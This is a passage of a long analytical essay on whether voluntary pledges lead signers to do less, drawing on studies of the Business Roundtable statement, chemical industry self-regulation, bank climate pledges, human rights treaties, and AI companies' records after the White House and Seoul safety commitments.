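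Dammann and Lawrence interpret signing as a signal. They assume that only some chief executives share the values in the statement, and that investors can't easily tell which ones do. A signer who later acts against those values risks public shaming and a reputation for dishonesty. Executives who never meant to comply are more likely to face these consequences, so they have more reason not to sign. On this account, investors can learn something about a company from its decision to sign, even if signing doesn't change the company. This is another selection effect, but with better companies signing instead of worse ones.

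The two studies disagree about what kind of company signed, partly because they measure different things. Dammann and Lawrence used environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores from the data company Refinitiv. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that the signers in their sample also had higher scores of this kind. But their earlier research had found that the scores rise with the amount a company chooses to disclose and are unrelated to its record of violations or emissions. If that is right, a higher score after signing could mean that a company treats its employees better, or just that it writes more about how it treats them. Legal penalties are probably the better measure of whether effort fell, though they capture only illegal conduct.

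Leaving Russia was a costly decision, so the same objection doesn't apply. The difference could reflect moral consistency, with executives feeling bound by what they had signed. Selection explains it equally well, since companies with well-known brands may have been both more likely to sign and under more pressure to leave. The difference was slight and came more than two years after the statement, but it does count against the idea that signing licensed these companies to ignore their stated values indefinitely.

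### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Responsible Care, an American chemical industry programme, resembles the AI pledges more closely than the Business Roundtable statement does. The Chemical Manufacturers Association created it in October 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion of the industry was poor and worsening, and companies feared stricter regulation.

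*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the association required all members to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained over 100 management practices. The codes covered areas such as pollution prevention and emergency planning, but did not specify how much pollution a company should cut. Each company set its own targets, much as AI developers set their own risk thresholds under the Seoul commitments. It then assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The programme did not require outside checks of these reports until it later introduced third-party certification. When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

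King and Lenox considered two possible effects on members. Meetings, shared advice and the risk of embarrassment in front of other chief executives might have encouraged them to pollute less. Or membership might have worked as a "smoke screen" that made it harder for outsiders to tell careful companies from careless ones, so members would face less pressure and could reduce their effort. The second effect is close to the reputation account of licensing.

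King and Lenox had unusually good data because American factories had been required to report their releases of toxic chemicals since 1987, three years before the programme began. They followed 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, until 1996, and weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was. They then estimated how much pollution to expect from a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry, and measured how far each facility was above or below that level.

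Companies that joined differed from non-members from the start. In 1990, members were more likely to be large and well known, and to pollute more than comparable companies. Dirtier companies had more to gain from the protection that membership offered.

After the programme began, its members improved more slowly than other companies, measured against what was expected for their size and branch of industry. The gap was 0.045 units a year, on a scale where companies typically differed from the average by 0.8. Over six years, it would add up to about a third of that typical difference.

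To deal with selection, King and Lenox also compared each company with itself over time. This removes the effect of any lasting trait, such as old equipment or careless management, that might make a company both more likely to join and slower to improve. The estimated shortfall was larger, at 0.070, but no longer statistically significant. This method could estimate the programme's effect only from the few companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, so the lack of significance is only weak evidence that the shortfall wasn't real.

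Their comparison of the years before and after the programme began is more informative. Before 1990, the association's members were reducing their emissions about as fast as other companies. Afterwards, the annual rate of reduction rose by about 10.8 percentage points among non-members but by only 1.7 among members. When measured by facility, the increases were 13.1 points for non-members and 5.7 for members. Members still reduced their pollution, and emissions across the industry fell by nearly half during the study.

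If, without Responsible Care, members would have improved as fast as non-members did, then E was smaller than E₀, which is licensing as defined here. But King and Lenox suggest that the programme could have affected non-members too, by drawing the attention of activists and customers to them. If so, non-members improved faster than they would have without the programme, and the comparison exaggerates how much members slackened.

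Members might also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier in 1990 than they really were. In that case, they might have improved more slowly partly because they had few easy reductions left. King and Lenox think that comparing each company with itself should largely remove this problem if the difference in reporting stayed constant.

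A later study addressed selection differently and reached a more negative conclusion. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant whose owner was not a member. Pollution across all the plants was falling by 4% a year, so the increase cancelled out about four years of progress.

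Their method relies on instruments, which are factors that affect whether a company joins but can't affect the pollution they measure in any other way. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Membership now requires less additional work, so Dow is more likely to join, and if it does, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member plant too. The pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly affect pollution in Louisiana. If plants like the one in Louisiana are dirtier when conditions at their owners' other plants favour joining, membership is the likely cause.

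This approach works only for companies with several plants. For the full sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used other instruments, including whether the company had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed. Companies that joined that early presumably did so for lobbying or publicity rather than for the programme, which had not yet been announced.

Both kinds of instrument could fail. Dow might use what it learned in New Jersey to clean up its operations in Louisiana. That would make membership look better than it was, so it cannot explain an increase in pollution. Past membership of the association is a more doubtful instrument, because companies that joined early for the lobbying may have differed in lasting ways, such as being more willing to resist regulation, which could also affect their pollution.

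The direction of the estimate is more certain than its size. In the earlier draft, which covered 2,735 plants, the main estimate was an increase of a few per cent in pollution per employee, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. Some versions of the analysis gave a reliable increase of 7% to 9%. The published figure for pollution relative to plant size is 15.1%. The figures varied with the sample and method, but none of the main analyses found that membership reduced pollution by more than a trivial amount.

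The draft also shows how simple comparisons could mislead, making the programme look like either a failure or a success. Without correction for selection, membership was associated with about 20% more pollution per employee, and the correction removed most of that difference. Yet between 1990 and 2000, average pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year at member plants and by only 2.6% a year at others.

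In the draft, membership also had a worse effect on cleaner plants than on dirtier ones. As in the Singapore showering experiment, those who were already doing well slipped most. This counts against the prediction that pledges do the most harm at companies that care least, but one finding from an early draft is weak evidence.

Responsible Care therefore provides fairly good evidence that a pledge without outside checks failed to improve its signers' conduct, and some evidence that it made their conduct worse. The cause is less clear. Membership may have reassured regulators and neighbours, or managers may have felt that they had done their part, and pollution figures aren't enough to separate these explanations.

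### Net-zero pledges by banks

Many banks have promised to cut the emissions they finance to net zero, usually by 2050. Lending is easier to observe than most corporate conduct, because regulators record who borrows from whom. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) uses these records to compare European banks that made climate commitments with banks that did not. The largest banks, and those that already lent most to polluting industries, were more likely to commit. The banks that committed did not then cut their lending to those industries any more than other banks did, and their borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets.

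This looks like the Business Roundtable result. The banks that signed already differed from the others, and signing made no visible difference. Licensing would predict that committed banks' lending became dirtier relative to that of other banks, but it did not.

Kacperczyk and Peydró (2022) reached a different conclusion in *Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel*, finding that companies with high emissions received less credit after their banks made climate commitments. The two studies cover different banks and commitments, which may account for the disagreement. Even the favourable result doesn't establish that the pledge caused the cut, because a bank that had already decided to lend less to coal companies would have had an obvious reason to announce it.

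### How the signers compared

The table includes only studies of pledges, not those that began with a company's general good conduct. "Worse" means that signers did worse than the comparison group, not necessarily that their conduct deteriorated.

| Study | Pledge | Comparison group | How signers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wry, reported by The Atlantic | Business Roundtable | Similar companies that did not sign, early in the pandemic | Worse on layoffs, payouts and relief; no earlier figures reported |
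| Raghunandan and Rajgopal | Business Roundtable | 3,961 companies weighted to match the signers, before and after signing | Worse before signing; no reliable change afterwards |
| Dammann and Lawrence | Business Roundtable | Other public corporations | Slightly better on leaving Russia; better on ESG scores |
| King and Lenox | Responsible Care | Non-member chemical companies, before and after 1990 | Worse: similar progress before, slower progress afterwards |
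| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | Responsible Care | Equivalent plants whose owners were not members | Worse: 15.9% more pollution |
| Sastry and colleagues | Bank climate commitments | Banks without commitments | The same |
| Kacperczyk and Peydró | Bank climate commitments | High emitters that borrowed from other banks | Better: less credit to high emitters |

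## Do governments do less after they or companies sign?

Signing could reduce what governments do about AI in two ways. A government that signs a declaration may feel, or appear, responsible enough to put off more demanding action. And when companies sign, governments and voters may decide they no longer need a law. Hardly anyone has studied either effect for AI, but political scientists have argued for more than twenty years about whether countries behave better after they ratify human rights treaties. Unlike AI declarations, these treaties are legally binding, but other states have little reason to enforce them, because a government that mistreats its own citizens does not directly harm anyone else's.

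### Do countries that ratify human rights treaties behave worse?

Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, compared 166 countries over nearly 40 years. The comparison covered genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's representation in politics. Countries that had ratified a treaty generally had better ratings than countries that had not. But peaceful, democratic and wealthy countries tend to treat people better anyway, so Hathaway needed an estimate of how each country would have behaved without ratifying. In simplified form, the model is

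abuse this year = b₁ × abuse last year + b₂ × years since ratification + other causes + country effect + time trend

The other causes include war, population, income and democracy. The country effect accounts for lasting differences between countries. If b₂ is positive, countries that ratified committed more abuse than the other terms would predict.

Hathaway reports ten results for treaties open to all countries. Only two, one for genocide and one for torture, were statistically significant, and in both cases ratification was associated with more abuse than expected. The genocide result appeared only when the model included the country effect, and the torture result appeared only when it didn't. The torture result could therefore have arisen because countries that already tortured more were more likely to ratify. If the ten tests were independent and treaties had no effect, two or more significant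 results would still occur about 9% of the time. Results for regional treaties were similar. In fully democratic countries, however, ratification seemed to be associated with better practice.

Hathaway's explanation resembles the reputation account of licensing. A government that ratifies a treaty announces a position. If other governments reward that position and rarely check the government's conduct, ratifying can relieve the pressure to make harder changes. Hathaway presents this as a possibility that the data do not rule out, and adds that ratification may have helpful and harmful effects that roughly cancel out.

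*Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005) went further and called the treaties "empty promises". Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui rated governments from 1976 to 1999 on a five-level scale of murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, and counted how many of six core United Nations treaties each had ratified. Each additional treaty was associated with a slightly worse rating. By their estimates, ratifying all six made about as much difference as being a quarter of a level more repressive the year before, or about two-fifths as much as a civil war. They describe this as decoupling, a gap between what governments commit to and what they do. They argue that ratifying sometimes even makes repression worse, because it makes a government look legitimate and others then find it harder to press for more.

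By contrast, they found that governments repressed people less in countries whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations. Membership of roughly 230 more organisations was enough to offset the effect of one treaty. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui think activists use the treaties to embarrass governments that never meant to comply.

Even if these results are correct, they do not establish licensing. Guatemala had ratified all six treaties by 1992, and abuses there reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. That would be licensing only if the government would have treated people better without ratifying. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a treaty that encourages repression from one that fails to stop a government already becoming more violent.

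According to Hafner-Burton's *International Regimes for Human Rights* (2012), repressive governments have joined the main human rights treaties about as often as governments that respect rights. Over thirty years, the chance that either kind of government had joined one of these treaties rose from about 20% to well over 90%. If reputation is the mechanism, as in Hong and colleagues' model, ratifying should have excused less abuse as more countries ratified.

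### Do the ratings measure abuse or reporting?

Researchers can't observe repression directly, so they score the annual country reports written by organisations such as the US State Department and Amnesty International. Hathaway recognised that countries might look worse after ratifying because outsiders learned more about them. In their 2003 critique, *Measuring the Effects of Human Rights Treaties*, Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks also objected to treating ratification as the moment when a treaty starts to matter. A government may change its laws before it ratifies or long afterwards, so comparing its record before and after ratification can miss the treaty's effect.

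Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui checked whether reporting on torture jumped after countries ratified the Convention against Torture. They drew a random sample of 15 countries and, for those that had ratified, compared the State Department's reports from three years before ratification, the year of ratification and three years after. The reports did not systematically devote more words to torture after ratification or describe it in more detail. This is some evidence against a sudden change in reporting, but a six-year window would probably miss a slow one.

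Fariss (2017), in *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, thinks the error arose because monitors have slowly come to expect more of governments, so the same conduct earns a harsher report than it once did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country cuts its cases of abuse from 100 to 80 over twenty years, while monitors go from counting half of all cases to counting 80%. The recorded total rises from 50 to 64, and the country seems to have become worse. Since ratifications also accumulated over those years, they would appear to be the cause. When Fariss used data that allow for the changing standard, countries that ratified showed more respect for human rights.

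One of Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's own checks fits this explanation. When they added a separate term for each year, which absorbs anything that changes for all countries at once, the estimated harm per treaty fell by half and was no longer distinguishable from zero. (That version also left out the previous year's rating, so the comparison isn't exact.)

Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, suspect that the newer, more favourable studies contain the opposite mistake. On Fariss's adjusted scores, repression began to ease in the 1970s, before countries ratified the Convention against Torture in the 1980s, 1990s and 2000s. Countries almost never withdraw from a treaty, so the years they spend under one are mostly later years, and any treaty would seem to work if conditions were improving anyway.

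Chilton and Posner checked whether chance alone could explain the positive estimates. They assigned ratifications to countries at random and ran the same analysis many times. An estimate based on real ratifications is convincing only if it is larger than those chance produces, and the positive estimates were not. Across five statistical models, three treaties and six measures of human rights, they found no robust effect. They kept their models deliberately simple and did not look for effects confined to certain kinds of country.

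Researchers still disagree about how much human rights have improved, and therefore about which scores to trust. But the finding that ratification worsens governments' human rights records has not held up well. For the average country, the evidence no longer supports either licensing or a reliable improvement.

### Why might a treaty help in some countries?

Ratification can have real effects in particular places even when the average effect is near zero. Simmons's *Mobilizing for Human Rights* found that ratification led to better practice on average. According to Chilton and Posner's summary of the book, seven of thirteen treaties were associated with improvements, largely in countries that had been neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies since the Second World War.

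Simmons (2012), in *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights*, explains why those countries should differ. Treaties work when people at home use them to make demands, and people do so when they have both something to gain and some chance of success. In a stable democracy they already have most of the rights in the treaty. In a stable autocracy they have a great deal to gain but almost no chance of getting it. Put invented numbers on this, with the gain measured in points:

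| | Gain if the demand succeeds | Chance of success | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable democracy | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Country in transition | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| Stable autocracy | 100 | 5% | 5 |

On this account, a ratified treaty raises effort because it gives other people a commitment to hold the government to. How the government feels about having signed matters little. Hathaway and Simmons disagree about where this happens, since Hathaway saw better practice in full democracies. Both results depend on dividing countries into groups, which makes it more likely that a pattern will appear by chance.

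### Do citizens excuse their own government?

Licensing could also work through voters. If people think better of their country after it takes a moral stand, they may tolerate worse conduct from it. In *How Does Shaming Human Rights Violators Abroad Shape Attitudes at Home?*, Bassan-Nygate explicitly tested moral licensing in two survey experiments in the United States. In the first, 1,200 people read about an imaginary country that violated human rights. Half read that the US government had condemned the country at the United Nations, and half read that it had not. The violations continued in both versions.

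The condemnation raised approval of the government's handling of the case from 3 to 5.3 on a seven-point scale, and belief that the US government respects human rights from 3.7 to 5.4. It also lowered opposition to torture in the United States from 5.8 to 5.6, a small licensing effect of about 0.11 standard deviations.

The evidence for it is weak, however. Support for international law, a planned measure, moved slightly the other way. In the second experiment, with 3,000 people, the effect on torture was statistically significant only after Bassan-Nygate adjusted for which country was condemned and for participants' characteristics. An experiment that size should detect an effect of 0.11 about 85% of the time without any adjustment, so the true effect is probably smaller. The effect seemed to come from people who read that the condemned country was not a US ally. Participants also thought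 the government was less moral when it criticised an ally, which at least fits a credentials explanation.

The large effects may matter more than the small one. A government gained approval for a statement that changed nothing, and people came to believe that the government respected rights at home. If a declaration on AI safety earns similar approval, ministers have less to gain from further action, even if voters become no more tolerant of dangerous AI.

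Officials do seem to care whether they can keep a promise, though. In *No False Promises*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor surveyed 95 experienced American policymakers and others involved in trade policy, including former members of Congress and senior trade officials. Participants read about a trade agreement and said how likely they would be to sign it. When they then learned that there was a 50% chance the United States would be unable to comply, their stated likelihood of signing fell by an average of about 15 percentage points.

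Half of them had read that violators would promptly lose some of the treaty's benefits, and the other half had read that there was no formal punishment. The fall was about three points larger with punishment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hafner-Burton and colleagues suggest that officials worry about reputation and about other countries retaliating. The researchers had reminded everyone that default could damage the country's credibility, which may have encouraged that worry. People who placed more weight on the future were also more reluctant.

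The experiment is about the decision to sign, not what happens later. If governments avoid promises they expect to break, those that sign will look better than those that don't because of this selection. But officials can fear breaking a promise only if its text is specific enough for others to recognise a breach.

### What did governments do after the AI summits?

Most of the AI declarations are not that specific. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They resolved to cooperate on research and develop policies suited to the risks, but set no budgets or deadlines. In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union backed cooperation between AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test advanced models. The Paris statement of February 2025 gave more attention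 to access and sustainability, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign it. The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, had "impact" rather than "safety" in its title.

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit. Much of this effort would presumably have happened without the declaration, because Britain built the institute out of a taskforce to which it had committed £100 million earlier that year. In July 2024 a new government said it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill. Moral licensing could explain this delay, but so could fear of driving away investment or annoying the US government.

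Britain also kept its institute open after refusing to sign in Paris, though within days the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus towards crime and national security.

In the United States, the reversal followed an election. The Biden administration announced a safety institute in the same week as the Bletchley summit. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, and that June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither moral credits nor moral credentials can explain the reversal, because the people who cut back had not signed and had openly criticised the earlier policy.

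Other signers passed laws. The Council of the European Union gave final approval to the AI Act on the day the Seoul summit opened, and South Korea's parliament passed a general AI law seven months after hosting that summit. The declarations can't have caused the European law, because the European Commission had proposed it in 2021. They might have led to South Korea's, although its legislators had been working on AI bills for years.

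This record includes some increases in effort, some reversals and some delays. Most of these changes have obvious political causes. There is also no good comparison group, because nearly all the governments that mattered most to AI development signed at Bletchley, including the United States, China, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Simmons's mechanism also has little scope here, because the declarations contain few definite promises that citizens could demand their governments keep.

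### Do company pledges reduce the demand for laws?

For pledges by companies, the experimental evidence is more worrying. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested how voters, activists and government officials respond when companies adopt voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

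That last result is the opposite of what Hong and colleagues' model predicts for reputation, which is that a pledge everyone signs gives no signer an excuse to do less. But people deciding whether to support a law ask whether a problem remains, and an industry-wide programme makes the problem look smaller. The White House and Seoul pledges, which most leading developers signed, may therefore give any one company little excuse to do less, yet considerably weaken the case for regulation.

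A similar effect can occur without a company's involvement. In *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein ran six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Support for a carbon tax fell when an easier measure was also available, a plan to enrol households in renewable electricity unless they opted out. Hagmann and colleagues think the easier measure gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. The effect disappeared when the researchers played down the cost of the tax and told participants how little the easier measure would achieve.

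Both studies' results can be explained without moral licensing, because people can reasonably want less regulation of a smaller problem, whether or not they feel virtuous. A pledge does harm if it reduces support for regulation by more than its own benefit justifies. Suppose a law would remove 80% of some risk and has a 60% chance of passing, so the expected reduction is 48%. Companies then sign a pledge that removes 20% by itself, leaving the law to remove the other 60 points. If the law's chance falls to 50%, the expected reduction is 20% plus half of those 60 points, or 50%, so the pledge has helped slightly. If the chance falls to 40%, the expected reduction is 44%, which is worse than having no pledge. The pledge helps only if the law's chance stays above about 47%.

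No comparable experiment has established how far AI pledges shift opinion, but companies have cited voluntary arrangements in arguments about legislation. In August 2025, while California was considering a bill on frontier models, OpenAI wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. It proposed that the state treat developers as complying with its rules if they had signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI was still accepting some regulation, since the European code is a way of complying with the AI Act, but its proposal would have let a signature elsewhere replace a duty in California.

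The bill, which Newsom signed that September, requires large developers to publish frontier safety frameworks, as companies had pledged in Seoul. Anthropic had endorsed it partly on the grounds that leading developers already followed similar practices. Three months after the first companies signed the White House pledge, Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. The companies' pledges did not stop either government from going further. Developers who have publicly agreed to a practice also find it harder to argue that a law requiring it is unworkable.

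## What did AI companies do after they signed?

AI companies have kept some of their promises and rewritten others, and outsiders cannot check many of the rest. By the end of 2024, the White House signers had publicly documented about half of what they promised. Ten of the 16 companies that signed at Seoul had published a safety framework by about the time it was due. Several leading developers have since weakened their promises to stop work on a model that becomes too dangerous, although some have also delayed or restricted models for safety reasons. Nearly all of this evidence is about whether companies kept their promises, because nobody has measured what they would have done without signing.

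### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the commitments' wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether a company keeps weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. A company earned a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed it met the indicator. The researchers did not count leaks, news reports or outside analysis.

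Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team then settled the rest. This is only moderate agreement, because two people awarding points at random, at the same overall rate, would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

OpenAI got the highest score:

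| Commitment | Points available | OpenAI's points |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 3 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 4 |
| Model weight security | 3 | 2 |
| Bounties for reporting flaws | 2 | 2 |
| Watermarking | 4 | 4 |
| Public reports on models | 7 | 5 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 3 |
| Help with society's challenges | 3 | 2 |
| **Total** | **30** | **25** |

OpenAI scored 25 out of 30, or 83%. It lost points because the researchers found too little public evidence that it had an insider-threat programme, reported its main model's limitations and appropriate uses, empowered its trust and safety team, or helped the public understand AI. Public reports account for almost a quarter of the points and red-teaming for only a tenth, but the weighting makes little difference. If all eight commitments counted equally, OpenAI would score 85%, and the average for all 16 companies would be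 49% instead of 53%.

Apple had the lowest score, 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk named in the commitments, and only those two showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The average is uncertain because Wang and colleagues give Palantir zero in their text but full marks in their tables. With full marks for Palantir, the average is 23%. Some signers develop few models and have few weights to protect. Others may have good security but prefer not to describe it, because details could help an attacker.

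The average score for watermarking was 92%, but half the companies got full marks only because they did not make audio or image models. Leaving watermarking out lowers the overall average from 53% to 47%. The researchers also scored Meta generously. They gave it the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though they thought encryption on its platforms prevented the detection of child sexual exploitation.

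These scores measure disclosure, so a zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't publish evidence of what it did. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly. A company may also have earned a point for something it would have done without signing. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which they had a commercial reason to do anyway.

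Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, and they did not score what those companies were doing before the pledge. Their automated search covered actions since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed, so some points could reflect work that was already under way. Their results therefore give a rough idea of how much of the promised effort was visible, but no estimate of E₀.

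Another voluntary pledge was just as hard to check. Twenty technology companies signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024 to combat deceptive AI content about that year's elections. A year later, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, credited companies with some useful steps but criticised the accord for lacking ways to hold them accountable.

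### Who published a safety framework?

The Seoul signers had until the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 to publish their frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the 16 original signers, already had frameworks when they signed in May 2024. Magic, which had not yet signed, was the only other company to have published one by that September, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024).

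Many of the others waited until the deadline. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which Wildeford wrote from Paris during the summit, lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42. Cohere and Naver also published theirs, which brought the total to ten of the original 16. xAI's was a draft, and it published the final version in August 2025.

The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors technology companies, applied a stricter test by asking whether each company had fulfilled every component of the pledge. In a press release, it reported that ten of the 16 had not. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B−. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the United Nations agency for digital technology, summarises the same results as six companies that met the commitments, four that partly met them and six that fell short.

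Two of the four companies that joined the pledge in February 2025, Magic and Nvidia, have published frameworks. In total, 12 of the 20 signatories have done so. METR had already counted 12 in March 2025, and the total was the same that December. Pressure to publish seems to have faded after the deadline passed.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signers with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Inflection's lack of a framework may matter least, since Microsoft had hired most of its staff two months before Inflection signed. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

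Not all of the frameworks include the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model that is too dangerous. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) are on both lists, and Cohere is on neither.

The number of original signers with a framework rose from three to ten in nine months, and much of the increase came just before the deadline, so the pledge probably affected at least the timing. This is the clearest case in which signing seems to have led companies to act sooner than they otherwise would have, though publishing a framework takes much less effort than following it.

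### How do outsiders rate the frameworks?

Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored all 12 frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria, many adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries. The median score was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%.

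These percentages are not comparable with those for the White House commitments, although they look worse. Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had shown that they did what they promised, while SaferAI judged whether the promises were good enough by the standards of much older industries and marked companies down for phrases such as "may consider". A company could therefore score badly with SaferAI and still keep every promise in its framework.

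The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, takes a broader view in its index. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in July 2026 on evidence gathered up to 3 June. Their grades for safety frameworks rank the companies in roughly the same order as SaferAI's scores:

| Company | SaferAI's score for the framework | Future of Life Institute's grade for the framework |
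|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Z.ai | No framework | D− |
| Mistral | No framework | F |

SaferAI scored the other frameworks between 8% (Cohere) and 24% (G42), but it had helped G42 write its framework. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that SaferAI assessed.

The institute's overall grades cover much more than frameworks, including current harms and whistleblowing. Anthropic came first with a C+. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, grades fell for OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek, rose for Meta, and stayed the same for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud. The lower grades are weak evidence of declining effort, because between the two editions the institute added indicators on military use and safety incidents, and the panel gained a member.

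The index includes two companies that did not sign at Seoul, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, Alibaba Cloud scored 0.87 overall. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, signed and scored 0.88. DeepSeek scored 0.47, and Mistral, which signed, scored 0.33. These scores show that a signature alone is weak evidence of a company's safety practices. But four companies are too few to support a conclusion about signing, and the index gives companies credit for having signed.

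The panel's main criticism was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. These are four of the six companies whose frameworks had covered both development and deployment. Some of the new terms depend on what competitors do. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

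A Google DeepMind spokesperson gave a general reply to the winter edition, saying the company would keep improving safety and governance "at pace with capabilities" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

The institute wants companies to promise a unilateral pause, and one of its indicators is whether a company's leaders have endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. These views may affect its judgement of how much harm the changes to the promises did, which is harder to verify than its finding that the promises changed.

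### Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's limitations and safety tests. Google had promised at the White House to publish reports on significant new models, and in Seoul to be open about how it handled severe risks. It had published a technical report on the first Gemini model the same day that model launched, in December 2023.

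Early that April, a Google product leader told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental. She said the company had already tested the model for safety and would publish a model card when the model became generally available. Google published a six-page card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Outside experts complained that the card had too little detail to judge the model's risks, and Google later published more about its tests for dangerous capabilities.

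In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling them and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute. But it also said the institute had received access only after the model's public release.

Google and its critics disagree partly about what "release" means. Google treated an experimental version as preparation for the real launch, whereas its critics thought the public needed the safety information as soon as it could use the model. The critics have the better argument, since a dangerous capability is just as dangerous in a version labelled experimental. The delay shows that Google took longer to report its tests than it had 15 months earlier, when it had already signed at the White House. It does not show that Google tested the model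 less.

xAI's lapse lasted longer. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its draft framework had committed it to share evaluation results, and published a card only that August. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that the draft set specific capability thresholds and that Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published the month after the model's release, no longer contained them.

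### OpenAI's computing power and its Preparedness Framework

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. OpenAI made this promise 16 days before it signed the White House pledge, and separately from it. It is one of the few safety promises by an AI company that include a number.

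The phrase "secured up to then" matters because OpenAI's computing power has grown quickly. Suppose it had 100 units in July 2023 and 1,000 units two years later. The promise would still be for 20 units, or 2% of the new total.

The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other teams. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". About half a dozen people familiar with the matter then told Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and that the team had never received anything close to 20%.

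Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. That August, he wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety work across the whole company. Unlike the earlier promise, this one was not limited to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, so it might involve much more, but it also covered many more kinds of work. Altman gave no figures for how much OpenAI was already using, so outsiders could not check either promise.

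If Fortune's sources are right, OpenAI broke the original promise. Even then, it's unclear whether the promise lowered the team's share. Without it, the team might have received even less, and Leike would have had no public number to point to.

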